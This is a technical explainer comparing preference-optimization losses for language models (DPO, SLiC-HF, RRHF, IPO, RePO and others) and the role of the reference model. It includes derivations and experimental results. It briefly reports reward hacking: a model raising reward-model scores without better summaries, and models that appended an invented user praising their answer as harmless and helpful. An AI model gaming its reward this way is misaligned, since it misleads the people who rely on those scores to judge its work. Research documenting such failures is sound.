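Developers mostly deal with pairs of similar quality by discarding them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes two examples. For Llama 3, Meta kept pairs whose chosen response was labelled "significantly better" or "better" and discarded pairs of similar responses. For Qwen2, Alibaba's developers sampled several responses per prompt and kept the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest. Hopkins and May had filtered translation pairs for the same reason in 2011. Such filtering selects data by the size of the quality gap, which plain preference labels leave out.

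Chen and colleagues tested whether the filtering is necessary. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each Chinese sentence, and BLEURT, a learned metric, scored them against the target text. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the marginally higher one counted as the winner. Adding about 16,000 tied pairs to 16,000 clear ones made DPO's translations worse. The same happened in French-to-English translation and in summarizing Reddit posts. The ties also kept the trained model closer to the reference model, as one would expect, since there is no reason to change the relative probabilities of two equally good outputs.

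The alternative is to tell the loss which pairs are ties. DPO computes a score for each response and treats σ(d) as the probability that the chosen one wins, where d is its lead in score. Chen and colleagues borrowed a change that Rao and Kupper had made to this kind of model in 1967:

P(chosen wins) = σ(d − α)

The probability of a tie is one minus the sum of the two win probabilities. With α = log 3 (about 1.1), two responses with equal scores tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. Training increases d on pairs with a clear winner, where α acts as a soft version of the margin δ in the hinge losses, and pushes d towards zero on tied pairs.

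With this loss, the tied pairs no longer hurt performance. The models matched ordinary DPO on clear pairs while staying closer to the reference model. On held-out translations, with β at 0.1, the new model's scores identified 71.7% of ties under the Rao–Kupper rule, compared with 33.1% for a DPO model trained only on clear pairs. The new model was less accurate on clear pairs (74.5% versus 87.1%) but more accurate overall (73.1% versus 60.1%).

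### The return of automatic scoring

That experiment used a metric and a target text to order the translations in each pair, just as BRIO had ordered its candidates, and only the loss was different. Similarly, a sentiment classifier had labelled the pairs for one of the three tasks in DPO's own experiments.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, also used automatic scores, but they needed neither human labels nor target texts. Minimum Bayes risk decoding generates many translations of a sentence and picks the one with the lowest expected error, in practice usually the one most similar, on average, to all the others. It tends to give better translations than beam search but takes more computation, because it has to generate and compare many translations of every sentence. Yang and colleagues ran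 it in advance, turned its rankings into preference pairs and trained the same model on them with DPO. With ordinary beam search, the trained model then translated about as well as the original model had with minimum Bayes risk decoding.

*BRIDO* applies much the same principle to BRIO's loss. It ranks each summary by its average ROUGE against the other candidates, optionally including the target text in the comparison. Lee and colleagues reason that correct facts will recur across candidates while invented ones will differ. On CNN/DailyMail, this raised the QAFactEval score from BRIO's 65.9 to 75.5, below BART's 80.6, and lowered ROUGE-1 from 47.7 to 45.8. Ranking by agreement avoids the faults of the target text, but it will also rank summaries highly for repeating a mistake that most of the candidates share.

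For open-ended chat, where such metrics work badly, the automatic judge is usually another language model. In the RRHF paper of April 2023, Yuan and colleagues trained a chat model called Wombat by collecting responses from four models, including ChatGPT, and having ChatGPT score them. On 80 test questions, Wombat beat Alpaca 616 to 567 but lost to ChatGPT 548 to 669. A month later, Zhao and colleagues noted that SLiC-HF could use such AI feedback in the same way as human feedback.

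More recent work treats the source of the preference order as one design choice among several. *DCRM* (2025) sorts common preference datasets by where the responses came from and how the pairs were labeled. It then rates each pair by its reward margin, the difference between the two responses' reward scores, relative to how much the texts differ. A large margin between two similar texts suggests that most of their differences matter. The paper uses this measure to choose pairs from a pool of responses, and models trained on them outperform those trained on the original pairs. *DCRM* thus uses the quality gap, which SLiC built into its margin loss, to select training data.

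Some datasets need no judgement of individual responses. In a DPO experiment in *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), which studies models that invent or misuse tools, a rule determines the chosen response. It is an honest refusal if the tool that the task requires is missing, and a correct use of the tool if it is available. *NaturalFlow* (2026), on simultaneous speech translation, describes DPO as naturally suited to large-scale AI-generated feedback, although DPO's inventors designed it for human comparisons.

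"Human preference" therefore no longer reliably describes preference data in general. The term still fits OpenAI's Reddit comparisons and the dialogue data behind RRHF's reward model. In much of the later work, people influence the preference labels only indirectly, by labelling the examples used to train a reward model, writing the target text, or writing the rule for judging outputs. People probably label only a minority of pairs directly, since a model can label millions of pairs for less than people would charge for thousands. This is a guess, because developers keep much of their training data private.

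## The Bradley-Terry derivation and the logistic loss

SLiC-HF and DPO came out in the same month, and both can train on the same human preference pairs. Zhao and colleagues applied an existing ranking loss to rankings from a new source. Rafailov and colleagues started from the objective that PPO maximizes and derived a loss on pairs that has the same optimal solution under certain assumptions.

### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

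For a prompt x, RLHF maximizes the average of the penalized reward given earlier, over outputs y that the model P being trained generates. With P_ref for the reference model, that reward is

r(x, y) − β log [ P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x) ]

For a fixed reward function r, one can write down the best P exactly:

P*(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of P_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over every possible output, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimizing the KL divergence of P from P*, minus log Z(x). Z(x) doesn't depend on P, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best choice of P is P*.

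The best model is the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose the reference model gives a dull summary probability 0.9 and a good one 0.1, and the good one's reward is higher by 0.2. With β = 0.1, the good summary gains a factor of e², or about 7.4, over the dull one, and its probability rises to 0.45. With β = 1, it rises only to 0.12.

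This formula was already known in reinforcement learning, but it is hard to use directly because Z(x) covers every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [ P*(y | x) / P_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which RLHF reward models already use, then removes Z(x). It gives each output a score, here the reward r(x, y), and assumes that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ). Both outputs answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels in the difference. The difference then depends only on the log-ratios h(y₁) and h(y₂), where h(y) is the trained model's log-likelihood for y minus the reference model's.

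The last step puts the model being trained in place of P* and maximizes the probability of the labels that people gave. The DPO loss on one pair is

−log σ(d), where d = β [ h(chosen) − h(rejected) ]

The implicit reward of y is β · h(y), and d is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's. Computing the loss takes four log-likelihoods, two from each model, and requires no sampling or separate reward model.

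The same method also works for longer rankings. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the outputs, then the best of the rest, and so on. In their appendix, Rafailov and colleagues use this model to derive a loss that would be DPO's counterpart to BRIO's list-wise loss. Their experiments used pairs. For one task they sampled four outputs per prompt and trained on all six pairs, much as BRIO does with its candidates.

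### What the derivation guarantees

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO does not restrict the rewards a model can learn, even though it only allows rewards of the form β · h(y). Adding to the reward an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model, so reward functions that differ only in this way are interchangeable. Each group of interchangeable functions contains exactly one of the form β · h(y).

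The promised result is that DPO's minimum is the same model that RLHF would reach with an ideal reward model and ideal optimization. It needs several conditions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. This rules out cycles, such as a majority preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.
- The reference model gives every output some probability. Ordinary language models satisfy this.
- The trained model can represent any distribution over outputs. A neural network cannot adjust each output separately, because all outputs share its parameters.
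- The data contain enough comparisons, covering enough outputs, to determine the rewards.
- Training reaches the global minimum of the loss.

No real training run meets all of these conditions. If the network cannot represent P*, for instance, the minimum is a compromise that depends on which pairs the dataset contains. The theorem also describes only the end point of optimization, and practitioners usually stop training well before reaching it.

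Rafailov and colleagues tested how well DPO optimizes the RLHF objective on a task with a known reward. The model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly. Both methods have the same objective, so PPO must have optimized it less well.

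In GPT-4 evaluations of Reddit summaries, DPO's output beat the target text about 61% of the time, and PPO's beat it 57% of the time. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. None of these experiments included a hinge loss, so they don't show whether the new derivation improved on SLiC-HF or RRHF.

### The gradient and its weight

In the earlier example, the better candidate A had a log-likelihood of −24 and the worse candidate B had −14. Suppose the reference model gives them −26 and −13. A's log-ratio is then 2 and B's is −1. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the difference d is 0.3. The DPO loss is −log σ(0.3), or about 0.554. At the start of training, when the two models are identical, it was log 2, or about 0.693.

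A hinge with a margin of 1 on the same lead gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. SLiC-HF's hinge, which uses plain log-likelihoods, gave 11. The trained model still assigns B about 22,000 times the probability of A, but A leads under DPO because training has raised A's probability relative to B's.

The gradient of the DPO loss is

−β · σ(−d) · [ ∇ log P(chosen | x) − ∇ log P(rejected | x) ]

The bracket is the same as in the pairwise hinge, so a training step raises the chosen response's log-likelihood and lowers the rejected one's. The factor σ(−d) is the pair's weight, which is 0.5 for every pair at the start and 0.43 for A and B now. It would be 0.95 if A trailed by 3 and 0.05 if A led by 3. A hinge on the same lead has a weight of 1 until d reaches 1, and 0 afterwards, so the logistic loss is close to a smoothed hinge.

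Rafailov and colleagues say that this weight matters because a naive version without it can cause the model to degenerate. The support in their appendix is thin, consisting of two summaries from a model trained by unlikelihood, which raises the log-likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without any weighting. Both summaries begin with a few sensible words and then repeat "when" until they end. They left the method out of their summarization and dialogue comparisons because its output was mostly meaningless, which they attribute to unconstrained minimization of the rejected response's likelihood.

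That explanation is convincing, since a model can lower the log-likelihood of a rejected response without limit. But the test removed the reference model along with the weight, because the reference model's log-likelihoods are constants and affect DPO's gradient only through the weight. The test also doesn't show that the weight must be logistic. A hinge loss gives equal weight to every pair that hasn't reached the margin and no weight to the rest, and SLiC-HF trained good summarizers this way. The two samples are evidence that training needs some way to stop pushing a pair apart, which both the logistic and hinge losses provide.

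(The appendix's derivation of the gradient swaps the chosen and rejected responses inside the weight, which would give the most weight to pairs the model already orders correctly. The formula in the main text is right.)

### Where DPO came from

DPO's loss is close in mathematical form to the calibration losses, but it was derived differently. For the closed-form optimum, the DPO paper cites work on reinforcement learning and control, including reward-weighted regression from 2007, which trains a model on its own actions and gives more weight to those that earned higher rewards. The related-work section covers RLHF, learning from AI feedback and preference-based reinforcement learning, but no calibration methods. BRIO, SLiC and RRHF are all absent from the paper's 51 references.

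The DPO paper's contribution statement supports the same conclusion. The project's early discussions concerned weighted regression as an alternative to PPO, and the initial analysis connected DPO with weighted regression and unlikelihood training. Of the methods the group considered, unlikelihood training was probably the closest to a calibration loss. BRIO had been public for more than a year by then, so the group could have known of it, but nothing in the paper suggests that DPO descended from it. Unlike RRHF's loss, DPO's seems to have been developed independently.

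### Hinge against logistic in experiments

The missing comparison came a few months later from Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*. Six of the seven authors had written SLiC-HF. They describe DPO as logistic regression on preference pairs and SLiC as almost a support vector machine, the classic classifier that uses a hinge loss. It is only "almost" one because SLiC also has a supervised term and ranks its candidates in a tournament. SLiC's hinge compares log-likelihoods, where DPO compares log-ratios, so Liu, Zhao and colleagues added a third loss that applies the hinge to log-ratios:

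max(0, 1 − d)

Here 1/β plays the role of the margin δ. With β = 0.1, the chosen response's log-ratio must lead by 10.

With all three losses, we can separate two changes that DPO made at once. Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model with each loss, on Reddit summaries and on dialogues from Anthropic's collection of helpfulness comparisons. They used three kinds of pairs: the original human comparisons, pairs that the SFT model wrote and a trained ranker labelled, and pairs from their own sampling method, RSO, which imitates sampling from P*. PaLM 2-L, a large language model, then compared each trained model's outputs with the target texts, and the table gives the win rates.

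| Task and source of pairs | Logistic on log-ratios (DPO's loss) | Hinge on log-ratios | Hinge on log-likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, human comparisons | 67.7% | 66.6% | 60.5% |
| Reddit, SFT model | 69.0% | 68.5% | 67.3% |
| Reddit, RSO | 71.9% | 70.8% | 69.3% |
| Dialogue, human comparisons | 24.0% | 22.9% | 15.7% |
| Dialogue, SFT model | 39.6% | 36.0% | 30.7% |
| Dialogue, RSO | 41.0% | 38.6% | 32.6% |

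Replacing DPO's logistic loss with a hinge on log-ratios lowers performance by 1.6 points on average. Replacing the log-ratios with plain log-likelihoods lowers it by another 4.6, so nearly three quarters of DPO's advantage over the plain hinge comes from the reference model.

Human ratings did not confirm the small advantage of the logistic loss. On a scale of 1 to 5, outputs from the model trained on RSO's pairs with the logistic loss averaged 4.02 on Reddit, against 3.97 for the model trained with the log-ratio hinge. On dialogue, the averages were 3.37 for the logistic loss and 3.60 for the hinge. Raters scored the two losses in separate tasks, each comparing three models trained with the same loss. Liu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the two losses perform similarly.

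The evidence against the plain hinge is weaker than it looks in the table. All the losses used β = 0.05, which gives the plain hinge a margin of 20, whereas SLiC-HF used a margin of 1. A setting that works for log-ratios, which all start at zero, may work badly for log-likelihoods. The experiment also left out SLiC's supervised term because it had not significantly improved the results. On Reddit, the plain hinge scored highest with both trained reward models that Liu, Zhao and colleagues used as additional judges. They interpreted this as reward hacking, meaning that the model learned to raise its reward score without writing better summaries. On dialogue, though, the plain hinge ranked last with every automatic judge.

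### One family of losses

In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) extended the two losses to a family. Their loss on a pair is f(d), where f can be nearly any standard loss for a binary classifier, as long as it slopes downwards at d = 0 so that training starts by favouring the chosen response. Statisticians have studied such functions for decades, but several had no counterpart in preference training before this paper.

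| Loss | f(d) | Value for A and B, d = 0.3 | Once the chosen response is far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^−d) | 0.554 | Keeps pushing, ever more weakly |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − d) | 0.7 | Stops at d = 1 |
| Squared (IPO) | (d − ½)² | 0.04 | Pushes back above d = ½ |
| Exponential | e^−d | 0.741 | Keeps pushing, ever more weakly |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − d)² | 0.49 | Stops at d = 1 |

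(Tang and colleagues write the squared loss as (d − 1)², which only changes the scale of β.)

They also proved that the link with RLHF does not depend on the logistic function. Minimizing f(d) directly leads to the same model as training a reward model by applying f to differences in its scores and then finding the best KL-penalized model for that reward. A hinge on log-ratios therefore has the same kind of guarantee as DPO. The Bradley-Terry model matters only for how to interpret the learned reward. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the logistic loss recovers their true reward function, up to a constant. The squared loss instead recovers the probability that an output beats a typical alternative, and it needs no assumption about how people choose.

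The new part of DPO's derivation was the score inside the loss. The derivation gave a reason to measure each output against the reference model, and it gave β the same meaning it has in RLHF, whereas δ in SLiC-HF is just a number to tune. The logistic loss was already standard in reward models, and in 2011 Hopkins and May had suggested a classifier of that kind for ranking translations. A hinge loss would have worked about as well as the logistic one.

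The theorem does not cover SLiC-HF as Zhao and colleagues trained it, because their loss used plain log-likelihoods rather than log-ratios. Tang and colleagues use the name SLiC for the hinge on log-ratios, without the supervised term, as does *Cal-DPO* (2024). *3D-Properties* (2024) keeps the original form, so "SLiC" in a table of results can refer to either loss.

Tang and colleagues compared the losses on Reddit summaries, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. For each loss they tried a range of β values and tested the model every 2,000 steps. Quality rose and then fell as the model moved away from the reference model, and the curves for the different losses had similar shapes and peak heights. But the best β was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and nearer 10 for most of the others. In a second evaluation, with PaLM 2 as the judge, the losses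 again performed about equally well, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of f.

### Does the loss still limit the KL divergence?

The RLHF objective penalizes KL divergence explicitly. DPO's loss contains no such penalty, and the derivation shows only that the loss's minimum respects one. Tang and colleagues examined what happens before training reaches that minimum. They found that while the trained model is still close to the reference model, any smooth f(d) acts approximately like the sum of two terms, one that favours the chosen response and one that penalizes the squared difference between the two log-ratios.

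This squared penalty resembles the KL penalty, but its gradient uses the responses in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty's gradient uses responses that the model currently generates. A model can therefore stay close to the reference model on the dataset's responses while drifting away from it on the responses it generates. In the language-model experiment, the squared penalty and the KL divergence rose together as long as both were small, with the KL divergence about ten times as large. With a small β, the squared penalty grew quickly and was a poor indicator of the KL divergence. β in DPO thus influences the distance from the reference model but doesn't reliably set it.

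### When one response always wins

Azar, Rowland and colleagues had raised a more basic objection in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024, first posted in October 2023). If everyone prefers y to y′, the Bradley-Terry model can produce a probability of 1 only if the reward gap is infinite. The optimal policy then gives y′ zero probability whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty has no effect on the pair.

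Few real preferences are unanimous, but a small sample of labels often is. If 80% of people prefer y, three labellers will all choose it about half the time. Most preference datasets have a single label per pair, so every pair in them looks unanimous.

The losses respond to this differently. For a pair that many people have judged, taken on its own, one can calculate the lead d at which the average loss is smallest:

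| Share who prefer the chosen response | Logistic (DPO) | Hinge on log-ratios | Squared (IPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 100% | No limit | 1 or more | 0.5 |

The main theoretical advantage of the logistic loss over the hinge is that it preserves the strength of the preference. The hinge requires the preferred response to have the same lead over the other whether a narrow majority or nearly everyone prefers it. However, the logistic loss puts no upper bound on that lead, while the squared loss preserves the strength of the preference and keeps the lead bounded.

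Azar and colleagues proposed the squared loss for this reason and called the method Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). It maximizes the probability that the model's output beats a typical alternative, minus a KL penalty. The RLHF objective, when Bradley-Terry holds, instead maximizes the average log-odds of winning, and log-odds go to infinity as a probability approaches 1. On a single pair, the IPO loss is

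[ h(chosen) − h(rejected) − 1/(2β) ]²

With β = 0.1, the target is for A's log-ratio to exceed B's by 5. The current difference is 3, so training widens it, but training would narrow a difference of 8.

Standard RLHF uses the same Bradley-Terry loss for its reward model, so it should have the same problem. Azar and colleagues suggest that it avoids this because reward models underfit. Practitioners regularize these models, which keeps the scores finite, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy during reinforcement learning. DPO simplifies RLHF by removing the separate reward model, but this also removes the protection.

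The best reply came from Tang and colleagues, whose paper shares six of IPO's seven authors. In a toy problem with three outputs and perfectly consistent comparisons, they again found that the logistic loss kept moving probability to the winner, while the hinge and squared losses limited this shift. But they add that preferences over real responses are almost never deterministic, and that the logistic loss behaves reasonably well in that case. Their summarization results support this.

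With only one label per pair, the loss still treats each preference as deterministic, so the reply is incomplete. But a network presumably cannot fit each pair separately in a short training run. Similar pairs with opposite labels push its parameters in opposite directions, which has some of the same effect as several labels on one pair. Stopping early also helps, as Azar and colleagues acknowledge. With β = 0.1, the loss on a pair falls to 0.01 only when the preferred response's log-ratio exceeds the other's by 46, and training often ends long before that.

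In DPO's own sentiment experiment, the continuation that the classifier scored higher was always preferred, so the labels were deterministic and the Bradley-Terry model was strictly false. DPO still earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. The objection correctly describes the minimum of the loss, but it seems to be a poor guide to what happens in short training runs. It should matter more for long runs on small datasets with clean labels.

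### The return of the hinge

In 2025 the hinge came back as an improvement on DPO's successors. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, started from SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO that uses no reference model. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token, s(y), and applies a logistic loss with a margin δ:

−log σ( β [ s(chosen) − s(rejected) − δ ] )

Without a reference model, β no longer has its original meaning. It only controls how sharply the weight of a pair falls as its lead passes δ. With β = 10, a pair that is 0.1 short of the margin has a weight of 0.73, and a pair 0.1 past it has 0.27. As β grows, these approach 1 and 0, which are the weights of a hinge. (The gradient as a whole also grows with β, but common optimizers such as Adam largely cancel such changes of scale.) Wu and colleagues therefore removed β and used the hinge itself:

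max(0, δ − s(chosen) + s(rejected))

For A and B, with average log-probabilities of −1.2 and −1.4 and δ = 0.5, the loss is 0.3.

Wu and colleagues first raised SimPO's β from 1 to 10 and found that results improved and then levelled off. RePO, the hinge version, performed about as well as SimPO did at the highest β values. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to open-ended instructions, RePO reached win rates of 51.1% with Llama 3 8B and 66.6% with Gemma 2 9B. The share of pairs past the margin, which no longer affect training, rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400. They see this filtering as useful because the model already separates those pairs well.

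The margin δ still needs tuning. Results improved as δ rose from zero but worsened beyond a certain point, even though the average lead in the training data kept growing. A variant called RePO++ combines the two shapes by giving pairs logistic weights below the margin and zero weight above it, so the worst-ordered pairs count most.

Wu and colleagues describe RePO as SimPO without β, and also as SLiC-HF without the weight λ of its supervised term. But SLiC-HF, unlike RePO, does not divide by length. RRHF is a closer match, because RePO's formula is RRHF's ranking loss with the margin restored. RePO's formula is therefore also identical to BRIO's loss for two candidates and α = 1.

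## The reference model as an anchor

Researchers were tying language models to frozen copies of themselves years before DPO. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao and colleagues) traces the KL penalty back to *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques and colleagues, 2017). OpenAI's summarization models used the penalty in 2020, and SLiC offered a version of it in September 2022, eight months before DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) can give the impression that DPO introduced the frozen reference model, because it writes out the losses of SLiC-HF, RRHF and DPO in one notation and only DPO's contains such a model. DPO changed the frozen model's place in the loss.

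### SLiC's KL term

SLiC adds λ times a second term to its ranking loss, to keep the model from straying too far from what it learned in fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues tried two versions of this term. One is cross-entropy on the target text. The other is the KL divergence between the trained model P and the frozen fine-tuned model P_ref, summed over the positions of the target text:

Σₜ Σᵥ P(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · log [ P(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / P_ref(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

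Here y is the target text and v runs over the vocabulary. At each position, both models predict the next token, and the term is zero only if their predictions agree everywhere.

(The formula in the SLiC paper has no sum over the vocabulary and covers only the target token. Taken literally, it would be smallest when the trained model gave that token about 37% of the probability that the frozen model does, which can't be the intention. The accompanying text describes a distance between distributions, and that requires the sum.)

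The two versions performed about equally well, but Zhao and colleagues recommended the KL version and used it in their final recipe. SLiC's best models were therefore anchored to a reference model.

SLiC ranks the candidates by their plain log-likelihoods, without using the reference model. Its KL term penalises the model whenever its predictions on a human-written text drift from the reference model's, even if every candidate is in the right order. In DPO, which has no such penalty, the gradient always favours the chosen response, and the reference model only affects how strongly.

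### A separate margin for each pair

Regrouping the terms of DPO's difference d shows what the frozen model does there:

d = β { [ ℓ(chosen) − ℓ(rejected) ] − [ ℓ_ref(chosen) − ℓ_ref(rejected) ] }

where ℓ_ref is the log-likelihood under the reference model. The second bracket stays constant during training. It does the job of the margin δ in a hinge loss, because the chosen response must lead by more than this amount before d turns positive. SLiC-HF uses the same δ for every pair. DPO's margin varies from pair to pair, since it equals whatever lead the reference model already gives the chosen response.

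For A and B from the earlier example, the reference model gives log-likelihoods of −26 and −13, a margin of −13. The trained model gives −24 and −14, a margin of −10. The margin has increased, so d is positive and DPO counts the pair as correctly ordered, even though B is still 10 nats more likely than A (a nat is one unit of natural-log probability).

If people had preferred B instead, the margin would be +13, and B's lead of 10 would count as too small under DPO. The sign of d depends on whether training has moved a pair in the right direction since the SFT stage, regardless of which response is now more probable.

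How far training keeps pushing depends on β. The model has to make up another 10 nats to bring A level with B. With β = 0.1, d is 1.3 by that point, and the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.21. With β = 0.01, d is only 0.13 and the weight is still 0.47. A small β therefore makes training more likely to reverse the order.

Measuring outputs relative to the reference model is useful because a text's log-likelihood depends heavily on its length and how unusual its words are, which may have little to do with its quality. A is twice as long as B, so training with a fixed δ has to overcome the full disadvantage this gives A. Subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood accounts for that disadvantage. However, a model can then finish training with the worse response still more probable, which is the problem candidate calibration was meant to correct.

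### Two arguments for doing without

SLiC-HF kept the cross-entropy term and dropped the KL version. Zhao and colleagues argue that cross-entropy also keeps the model close to the SFT model, without a second copy of the weights. This is roughly right, since cross-entropy on target texts produced the SFT model, but it constrains the model less than KL does. Suppose the next word of the target text is "approved", and the SFT model gives "approved" a probability of 0.6, "passed" 0.3 and "rejected" 0.1. If the ranking loss swaps the last two probabilities, the cross-entropy on "approved" doesn't change, while the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.22.

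Yuan and colleagues had a different argument for leaving the reference model out of RRHF. In PPO, the KL penalty affects the reward because the model keeps changing while it generates responses. RRHF can collect all its responses before training starts, when the model and its frozen copy are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and the penalty would change no reward.

That argument shows only that a penalty on the rewards would be pointless, not that the model stays close to where it began. Training on a fixed set of responses can still change what the model writes. But the reward model never scores the new text, so training can't reinforce the reward model's mistakes about it.

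Yuan and colleagues also tested RRHF on newly generated text. In the online run described earlier, which ended in empty pleasantries, the model generated fresh responses every 32 optimization steps and reached a reward of 0.34 and a perplexity of 63.78. When they repeated the run with a KL penalty in the rewards, using a coefficient of 0.01, the reward was −0.86 and the perplexity 19.76. Ordinary RRHF and PPO had both reached a reward of −1.03, so the online version with this anchor did better than either, at least according to the reward model.

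The penalty was light. If it had the same form as in PPO, an output lost one point of reward only when its log-likelihood was 100 nats higher under the trained model than under the frozen one.

Another variant generated new responses only at the start of each three-epoch round. Over three rounds without any penalty, the reward rose from −1.02 to −0.94 and perplexity stayed near 14.5. But Yuan and colleagues warn that models trained on refreshed samples, whether in rounds or continuously, can learn to exploit the reward model. Some models added an invented user who called the answer harmless and helpful, and the evaluation cut off such text before scoring.

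So the need for an anchor seems to grow with how often an imperfect reward model scores the model's new text. The evidence comes from a handful of runs with one reward model, which also supplied the final scores. Yuan and colleagues didn't adopt the online version, because it needed the reference model and the extra tuning that RRHF was meant to avoid. It also took about 30 hours to train, compared with 4 to 6.

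### DPO with a weaker anchor, and with none

DPO normally trains on fixed pairs too, so by RRHF's argument it might not need a reference model. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) tested this. Its first author had also led BRIO, which its second author co-wrote.

They trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models on UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 pairs of answers scored by GPT-4. One model was built on Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2. They first varied β. The table shows length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. The other columns give the share of validation pairs in which the model gave the chosen response the higher probability.

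| β | Mistral, win rate | Mistral, chosen more probable | Tulu 2, win rate | Tulu 2, chosen more probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 7.57% | 43.5% | 8.50% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03% | 49.5% | 9.38% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29% | 51.3% | 9.96% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06% | 54.4% | 10.46% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25% | 60.5% | 7.86% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36% | 70.4% | Degenerate text | 68.0% |

The first row shows that the case of A and B is common. Both SFT models gave the rejected response the higher probability in more than half of the pairs, so DPO's margin was negative for those pairs. At β = 0.1, a value used to train two well-known DPO models, Mistral's implicit reward was higher for the chosen response in 72% of pairs, but the model gave that response the higher probability in just under half. As β fell, training reversed the order of the responses in more pairs.

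The win rate, however, peaked at β = 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu 2, and halving β again made both models worse than they had been at 0.1. Liu, Liu and Cohan looked at individual tokens to find out why. With a small β, the probabilities of a few tokens had changed enormously, while most had changed little. The token that marks the end of a response had lost the most probability, and answers had grown longer. DPO's anchor applies to the response as a whole, so it allows extreme changes to single tokens.

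Next they removed the reference model and left the rest of the loss as it was:

−log σ( β [ ℓ(chosen) − ℓ(rejected) ] )

This loss is DPO with a margin of zero for every pair, as though the reference model gave every possible output the same probability. It provably corresponds to a reinforcement learning objective that replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability widely.

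A third loss kept a frozen model but did not give it the prompt. The frozen model's margin for a pair then depends only on how probable the two responses are without the prompt. For each loss, the table shows the Mistral model at its best β.

| Reference model | Best β | Win rate | Chosen more probable | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 7.57% | 43.5% | 205 |
| SFT model (DPO) | 0.01 | 16.25% | 60.5% | 359 |
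| SFT model without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63% | 60.2% | 389 |
| None | 100 | 12.84% | 69.7% | 745 |

The reference-free loss improved on the SFT model but scored 3.4 points below DPO, and its answers were twice as long. Its best β was 100, which Liu, Liu and Cohan attribute to higher entropy preventing degeneration. A simpler explanation may be that a logistic loss with so large a β is almost a hinge, as in the step from SimPO to RePO, though here the hinge has no margin. Tuning had in effect turned the loss into RRHF's ranking loss without its length normalization, and a hinge gives no gradient once a pair is correctly ordered.

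Hiding the prompt from the reference model lowered performance by 2.6 points but hardly affected response length. Although the frozen model could not distinguish relevant answers from irrelevant ones, it still prevented most of the growth in length. This suggests that much of what the reference model does in DPO is simply to correct for the low log-likelihoods of long or unusual texts.

If the reference model acts as an anchor, something that takes less compute might replace it. Possible substitutes include dividing a sequence's log-probability by its length, as BRIO and RRHF do, and adding a supervised term, as all four of the earlier methods do. Liu, Liu and Cohan left out such substitutes to isolate the reference model, so their experiment cleanly tests removing it but is poor evidence on whether a substitute could replace it. They also used GPT-4 as the judge and collected no human ratings.

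### Borrowing a stronger reference model

DPO's loss does not require the reference model to be the SFT model. Liu, Liu and Cohan tried two stronger references: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which wins 20.55% of the time on the same benchmark, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which wins 34.40%. The trained Mistral model's win rate rose from 16.25% to 20.25% with the stronger Mistral model as its reference, but fell to 15.37% with Llama 3. Tulu 2 showed the opposite pattern, and its win rate rose from 10.46% to 11.17% with Llama 3 but fell to 7.85% with Mistral.

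Their explanation is that the reference model has to resemble the model in training, perhaps in architecture or pretraining data. This fits all four results, but many other explanations could too, since the results come from only two trained models. The reference model and the model in training don't need the same tokenizer (Llama 3 and Tulu 2 use different ones), because DPO's loss uses only the total log-probability each model assigns to a response.

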